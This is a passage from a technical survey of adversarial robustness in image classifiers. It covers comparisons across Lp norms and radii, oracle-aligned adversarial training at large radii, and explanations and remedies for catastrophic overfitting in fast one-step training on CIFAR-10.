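Some of this reshuffling occurs because the ranking mixes networks trained for different norms. Twelve of the twenty were trained for L∞ alone. Among those twelve, the Gowal network still drops from first under L∞ to eighth under L1 and tenth under L2, and a network by Rebuffi and colleagues leads under L0, L1 and L2. But the gaps among the twelve are smaller than in the full ranking. Under L1, the Rebuffi network scores 31.6 out of 100 on the area index and the Gowal network 25.5, while the Jiang network, which is not one of the twelve, scores 81.9.

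The rankings are more consistent across norms on ImageNet, where all ten models were trained for L∞. One network ranks first under L0, L1 and L2 and third under L∞. Changing the norm therefore doesn't always overturn a ranking, and it probably matters most when the models were trained for different norms.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L∞ ranking under several norms. Accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points lower than under L∞ alone, and accuracy under each model's worst norm was 23.5 points lower. L1 was consistently the weakest. (The abstract calls 23.5 points the gap between average and worst case, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.)

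Talluri's result agrees in direction with the other evidence, but the drop looks too small. One of the ten models is the 2020 network by Gowal's group, which lost 57.5 points between L∞ and L1 in Croce and Hein's test. Talluri used an older L1 attack, EAD, and L1 radii from 1 to 10, all below the usual 12. Weaker attacks and smaller radii both make the drop smaller.

### No exchange rate between radii

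Comparing robustness across norms requires a radius for each norm, and geometry alone doesn't determine which radii correspond. Matching them by volume has limited value because volume reflects the typical points in a set, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Matching the volume of the L∞ box of radius 8/255 would give a radius of about 0.84 for L2 and about 35.5 for L1, both well above the usual values.

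Researchers use quite different combinations of radii across norms. *S2O* (2026) reports results for networks trained against several norms at two sets of radii. Between the sets, the L∞ radius quadruples and the L2 radius triples, while the L1 radius stays the same.

| Comparison | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | not tested | 7.8 |
| Croce and Hein, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
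| *S2O*, CIFAR-10, first set | 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| *S2O*, CIFAR-10, second set | 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Croce and Hein, ImageNet | 4/255 | 2 | 255 |
| Scionis and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

Which norm looks hardest can depend on the combination of dataset and perturbation radii. Croce and Hein found L∞ the most difficult of the three norms on CIFAR-10 and L1 the most difficult on ImageNet, but their L1 radius on ImageNet was more than six times the radius Scionis and colleagues used.

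The same problem affects claims about how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Bunzel found that RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models for L2 at 0.5 have the smallest drop in clean accuracy, and some match ordinary networks. Under L∞ at 8/255, no robust model matched an ordinary network of the same architecture. This doesn't show that L2 robustness generally requires a smaller loss of accuracy, because 0.5 may be a less demanding radius.

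### Does equal damage make a fair comparison?

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, set the radius by its effect. They measure a model's clean accuracy, divide it by three, and choose the radius at which an attack lowers the model's accuracy to that level. They repeat this for every model, dataset and norm. Their norms come from the family

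$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

with p between 1 and 2, so L∞ is not among them.

Duhme and colleagues held the damage equal across attacks, which suits their own question of how the norm affects the shape of a perturbation. If one attack did much more damage than another, its perturbation might look different for that reason alone. They found the best balance of sparse and smooth perturbations at p between 1.3 and 1.5. Measured sparsity peaked near 1.3 instead of at 1, partly because they had to use a different attack algorithm at p = 1.

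Equal damage, where each model is attacked at the radius that cuts its accuracy to a third of its clean value, cannot rank models by accuracy because it fixes that accuracy in advance. Suppose two networks each have 90% clean accuracy, and one falls to 30% at an L2 radius of 1 while the other does so at 0.5. Both score 30%, and only the radii show that the first is more robust. Comparing the radii would be a legitimate test, but it would compare only one point on each network's accuracy curve, in a single norm. The target also varies with clean accuracy, from 22% for a network with 66% clean accuracy to 31% for one with 93%.

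If one instead matched the radii across norms on a single reference model and used them for every model, the choice of reference would determine whether the comparison favored networks trained against L∞ or L1 attacks. In Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 results, the L∞-trained network has 48.1% accuracy under L∞ and 6.3% under L1, so equalizing the two would require a smaller L1 radius. The L1-trained network has 22.1% under L∞ and 59.5% under L1, so equalizing those would require a larger one.

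Perturbations that reduce accuracy equally may also differ in visibility, and they may change the correct label. A very robust model would lose two thirds of its accuracy only at a larger radius, where the original labels might no longer fit many of the perturbed images.

### Why keep L∞?

L∞ has practical advantages whether or not it is the right measure of visible change. Anyone can check that an attack stays within the limit by subtracting the original image and finding the largest absolute difference. L1 and L2 norms are also easy to compute, but projecting onto the L∞ box only requires clipping each value separately.

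L∞ attacks also seem closer to their limit. Scionis and colleagues scored sets of attacks by how close they came to the best known result. Tripling the computation raised the average score by 0.28 points under L∞, 0.73 under L2 and 1.12 under L1. At the usual radii, their largest L2 set reduced accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did on models not used to design that set, whereas AutoAttack remained slightly stronger under L∞. They attribute this to researchers having given L∞ more attention, so attacks under other norms may catch up.

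A fixed norm and radius also make results comparable over time. The current leader's AutoAttack score is almost 30 points higher than that of the Mądry group's 2017 network at the same radius. Bunzel can compare models by year of publication for the same reason. If the norm changed now, new scores could not be compared directly with the old ones.

The record covers only one kind of robustness, and RobustBench's L2 ranking adds little to it because L∞ training already gives substantial protection under L2. An L1 test at a stated radius would add more, since it would separate the Gowal and Jiang networks by 43 points, while AutoAttack at the usual L2 radius separates them by only two.

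## What happens when models are trained for larger radii?

CIFAR-10 networks trained at 16/255 classify fewer unaltered images correctly than networks trained at 8/255, and with some training methods they are also less robust to attacks within 16/255. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training uses the original label for every attacked image, even if the attack has made it look like something else. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain et al., 2022) shows a frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack within 16/255. The network is trained to label this image "frog", while it learns from real photographs of deer to label similar features "deer".

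They divide the radii for CIFAR-10 into low, moderate and high. At a low radius, such as 8/255, they assume that perturbations are imperceptible and leave the human label unchanged, so a network should give the same answer for every image in the box. At a high radius, such as 32/255, many attacks change the human label, and they see no practical use for robustness there. At a moderate radius, such as 16/255, some attacked images look partly like another class, while others still clearly show the original object. An ideal network would change its answer exactly when people change theirs, and could give any answer if people see no class.

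The studies of human labels described earlier suggest that 8/255 is too high to count as low for some images. The limits also depend on the dataset. Addepalli and colleagues call 4/255 low and 12/255 moderate for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, because many of its photographs have little contrast.

### Training at 8/255 and at 16/255

Addepalli and colleagues trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, at 8/255 and 16/255 to test how well existing methods work at a larger radius. PGD training is the Mądry group's method. TRADES uses the labels only for clean images and trains the network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, builds on TRADES and also shifts the network's parameters in a harmful direction before each update. Friendly adversarial training stops an attack once the network has misclassified the image a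 set number of times, and raises that number during training. The last column uses GAMA, a gradient attack with 100 steps.

| Training method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |
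| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% |

With PGD, training at the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points. With TRADES, it lowers every score, and accuracy at 16/255 drops by almost half. The best of these methods at 8/255 is therefore not the best at 16/255.

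The label conflict can't explain this difference on its own, because both methods used the same photographs, network and radius. One possible reason is that a TRADES network can make its outputs on clean and attacked images similar by becoming less certain about both. The attack used in training may also matter. TRADES trains on perturbations chosen to change the output most, and Addepalli and colleagues found such attacks weaker than those that maximize the cross-entropy.

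The comparison doesn't show how much of the lost clean accuracy comes from wrong labels. Finding out would require training without the invalid images and checking whether the accuracy returned. The comparison also covers only one small network, and the TRADES result might improve with a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

Shaeiri and colleagues had already found in 2020 that standard adversarial training works poorly at large radii, because the loss stops improving very early. Their remedy, extended adversarial training, trains at 8/255 and then at 16/255 for only five epochs (passes through the training data). Another method, ATES, stops each attack once a wrong class scores higher than the correct one by a set margin, and this margin grows during training. In the *Supplementary Material* by Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, ATES at 16/255 gives 66.78% clean accuracy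 and 26.50% under GAMA at the same radius. Extended training with PGD gives 72.04% and 23.01%. Like friendly training, both methods keep more clean accuracy than PGD training does but are less robust at 16/255.

### Training that allows the label to change

Addepalli and colleagues proposed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), where "oracle" means the human judge. It starts from AWP and works as follows on CIFAR-10.

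1. For the first quarter of training, the attack radius is 4/255. It then grows steadily and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Up to 12/255, the network learns to give an attacked image the same output as the clean one. Beyond 12/255, in the last quarter of training, two kinds of training step alternate.
3. One kind uses perturbations meant to keep the human label. The attack raises the cross-entropy minus a penalty for LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, so it prefers perturbations that leave the image looking similar. The network still has to match its output on the clean image.
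4. The other kind uses perturbations that may change the label. An ordinary gradient attack first runs at a larger radius, 24/255, and the network's output on that image becomes part of the target. The method then clips the perturbation to the current radius and trains on the clipped version.

If $\hat\delta$ is the perturbation at 24/255, the target in step 4 is

$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta)$$

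where f gives the ten class probabilities and α falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network gives the clean frog a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and gives the heavily attacked version 20% and 70%. With α = 0.8, the target is 76% frog and 18% deer. The network should still answer "frog", but with less confidence.

The method labels these images with the network's own predictions instead of human labels. It relies on the tendency of attacks on robust networks to add features of another class. If the network wrongly classifies meaningless speckle as a deer, this step reinforces the mistake, though with a weight of at most 0.2.

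The LPIPS penalty depends on the network that computes it. Attacks on an ordinary network usually leave the object recognisable. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, which Laidlaw and colleagues used, did not separate these attacks from attacks on a robust network, but distances computed with an adversarially trained network did. OA-AT therefore computes LPIPS with a running average of the weights of the network it is training.

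### What the method gains

A ResNet-18 trained with OA-AT reaches 80.24% accuracy on clean images, 50.88% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.05% at 16/255. The best AWP network, trained at 8/255, reaches 80.47%, 49.87% and 19.23% on the same three tests. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, both methods reach about 85.3% on clean images, and OA-AT leads by 58.04% to 56.17% at 8/255 and by 26.57% to 23.11% at 16/255. OA-AT also improves accuracy under L1 attacks of radius 5 from 37.29% to 45.72%, although it trains only on L∞ perturbations. Training takes about as long as with AWP.

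OA-AT's lead at 16/255 holds only among networks with similar clean accuracy. In the same tests, the network trained with plain PGD at 16/255 has 26.73% accuracy under GAMA at that radius, compared with 22.73% for the OA-AT ResNet-18, but it misclassifies 15 more of every 100 unaltered images.

Addepalli and colleagues also trained OA-AT without some of its parts, which shows where the gain in clean accuracy comes from. In the table, "label-aware parts" means the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target.

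| Version of the method | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 16/255, no label-aware parts | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| Growing radius, no label-aware parts | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Growing radius, both label-aware parts | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Increasing the radius during training adds 5.5 points of clean accuracy, and the label-aware parts add another 3.1. So most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from a training schedule that has nothing to do with what people see. The label-aware parts also improve accuracy at 8/255, but they lower it at 16/255 under both attacks.

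### Are gradient-free attacks a fair test at 16/255?

Addepalli and colleagues evaluate networks at 8/255 with AutoAttack and GAMA, but at 16/255 they rely mainly on two attacks that use no gradients: Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, and RayS, which needs only the network's predicted labels. They count an image as robust if neither attack causes the network to misclassify it. They reason that these attacks cannot follow a robust network's gradients to make a frog look like a deer, so the altered image should still look like a frog.

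The choice addresses a real problem, but it also raises the scores. OA-AT's ResNet-18 has 29.56% accuracy under the two gradient-free attacks at 16/255 and 22.05% under AutoAttack. The 7.5-point difference could come from images that AutoAttack turned into another class, or from genuine errors that the random searches missed.

Results at 12/255 suggest that most of the gap between Square Attack and GAMA at 16/255 comes from errors that Square Attack misses. Addepalli and colleagues treat perturbations up to 12/255 as imperceptible during training. Under this assumption, GAMA cannot lower accuracy at 12/255 by changing an image's true class. OA-AT's accuracy at that radius is 43.20% under Square Attack and 36.01% under GAMA, a gap of 7.2 points, compared with 8.4 points at 16/255. For AWP, the gap grows from 7.6 points to 8.9. If the assumption holds, the gap at 12/255 comes entirely from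 Square Attack being weaker, and most of the gap at 16/255 probably does too.

Addepalli and colleagues assume that gradient-free perturbations always keep the label. This is plausible, but they support it with example pictures rather than labels collected from people. If the assumption is correct, 29.56% is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against perturbations that keep the label at 16/255.

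The ranking of the methods depends less on the choice of attack. OA-AT beats AWP under both kinds of attack, and PGD training at 16/255 beats OA-AT under both, scoring 32.25% to OA-AT's 31.16% under Square Attack. The paper reports both scores, which is more informative than reporting one.

### High-contrast images tolerate more

Addepalli and colleagues suggest that contrast is an important reason some photographs change label at a smaller radius than others. In their examples, high-contrast images keep their label even at large radii, while low-contrast images start to look like another class at much smaller radii. This fits the earlier geometric argument that an attacker needs a smaller radius to flatten a low-contrast picture to grey.

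Addepalli and colleagues measure an image's contrast by taking the 20% of its pixels that deviate most from its average colour and computing how much their brightness varies. They sort the test images by contrast and divide them into ten groups. OA-AT's advantage over AWP under gradient attacks at large radii grows with contrast. They conclude that OA-AT makes networks more robust on images that still show the original object, and not on images that have changed class.

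That conclusion is reasonable, but the pattern could have another cause. If both networks fail on nearly all the low-contrast images at 16/255, their accuracies on those images can't differ much, regardless of what people see in them. Human labels for attacked images in each of the ten groups would settle the question. Even without those labels, the finding is a good reason to report accuracy at large radii separately for high-contrast images, whose original labels are most likely to still be correct.

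### Catastrophic overfitting

All the training methods so far compute several attack steps for every batch of images, which is slow. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in 33 minutes with one-step FGSM attacks and in 116 minutes with PGD. But with one-step training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while the network still resists the one-step attack and classifies clean images well. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting because the network has overfitted to one particular attack.

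A larger radius makes the failure more likely, because FGSM then relies on a single gradient over a longer distance. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with several one-step methods and tested each network at its training radius. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, except for the last column, which gives the clean accuracy of the network trained at 16/255.

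| One-step method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 74.61% |
| FGSM with a random start | 35.77% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.20% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 41.65% | 30.17% | 22.50% | 52.89% |
| FGSM with an adaptive norm | 42.43% | 32.13% | 25.89% | 58.43% |

A random start, one of the first remedies, prevents the collapse at 8/255 but not at 12/255. It is unreliable even at 8/255, since the same method ends with 0.00% accuracy under PGD in another set of results by Mehouachi and Jabari. Later remedies listed in *SORA* include more noise, penalties on the loss and step sizes that adapt during training.

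### Three explanations

Mehouachi and Jabari, who proposed the adaptive norm in the last row, blame concentrated gradients. FGSM moves every colour value by the full radius, even if its gradient is almost zero. For a gradient g with d entries, the angle θ between the gradient and its pattern of signs satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2}$$

If all 3,072 entries of the gradient have the same size, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step is 1, so FGSM moves in the direction of the gradient. If 30 entries are equally large and the rest are close to zero, the cosine is about 0.1, so FGSM moves almost at right angles to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradients become sharply more concentrated in fewer entries when the collapse begins.

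For each image, their remedy uses a norm between L2 and L∞ that is closer to L2 when the gradient is concentrated, so that colour values with tiny gradients move less. But this also makes the perturbations smaller. In the norm with exponent 32, for example, a perturbation spread evenly over the image moves each value by only 78% of the radius. Some of the stability may therefore come from training against a milder attack.

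Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small mark to some training images so that the network associates the mark with a class. They argue that in one-step training, the perturbation itself acts as the mark. It contains a pattern typical of the image's correct class, and the network learns to classify the image by that pattern instead of by the object. PGD perturbations lack this pattern, so the network fails on them.

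On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start produced a ResNet-18 with 80.80% accuracy on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD. Penalising perturbations that resembled the average for their class prevented this collapse and raised accuracy under 50-step PGD to 21.00%. This supports the idea that class-specific patterns in the perturbations contribute to the collapse, though the penalty may also have stabilised training in other ways.

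The newest account, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), examines how the network's parameters move. Pan trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations went from 0.82 before the drop to 0.00 after it.

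Pan also kept a running average of the parameters, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss put almost no pressure on the network to reverse the change. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, so a weak attack would not have revealed it either.

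These explanations may well describe the same event as it appears in the gradients, the perturbations and the parameters. Each group can prevent the collapse by addressing the cause it suspects, but that doesn't show which change comes first.

### Preventing the collapse at 16/255 and above

Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain a few parameters far from the average size in their layer, and they added a penalty for such outliers. With this penalty, all three of their training runs at 16/255 stayed stable. Training collapsed in every run with GradAlign, an older method that penalises gradients that change direction within the box. But Mehouachi and Jabari report 26.24% accuracy under PGD for GradAlign at the same radius on a larger network, so whether a remedy works depends on the rest of the training set-up.

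Pan prevents the collapse by resetting the network to its running average whenever its PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of the four runs that used them. Four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate, and Pan tested only a radius of 8/255. The resets also fail with plain FGSM training, where the average eventually loses robustness too.

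Stable training at 16/255 doesn't necessarily produce a useful model. The next table lists two of the stabilised one-step methods alongside the ten-step methods from the earlier comparison, all on a ResNet-18. "Stored start" means the attack begins from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs.

| Training | Attack steps | Training radius | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
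| AWP | 10 | 8/255 | 80.47% | 19.23% |
| OA-AT | 5, later 10 | growing to 16/255 | 80.24% | 22.05% |
| Random start and outlier penalty | 1 | 16/255 | 74.84% | 15.70% |
| Stored start and outlier penalty | 1 | 16/255 | 65.33% | 22.21% |

The network with a random start and the outlier penalty was trained at 16/255 but does worse on both measures than an AWP network trained at 8/255. The version with a stored start matches OA-AT at 16/255, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. The groups used different training schedules, which could explain small differences but are unlikely to explain a 15-point gap on their own.

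The evidence for radii above 16/255 comes from larger photographs. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned an already robust transformer on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. When they updated all its parameters, training with FGSM worked nearly as well as training with PGD at 8/255. At 16/255, FGSM training led to catastrophic overfitting, and its best robust accuracy was 10 points lower. At 24/255, neither attack produced a good network.

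Adjusting only the final layer prevented the collapse even at 32/255, probably because the network could no longer change its learned features. But robust accuracy at that radius was only about 6% with FGSM and 12% with PGD. Zhao and Bagchi attribute the remaining difference to FGSM being the weaker attack.
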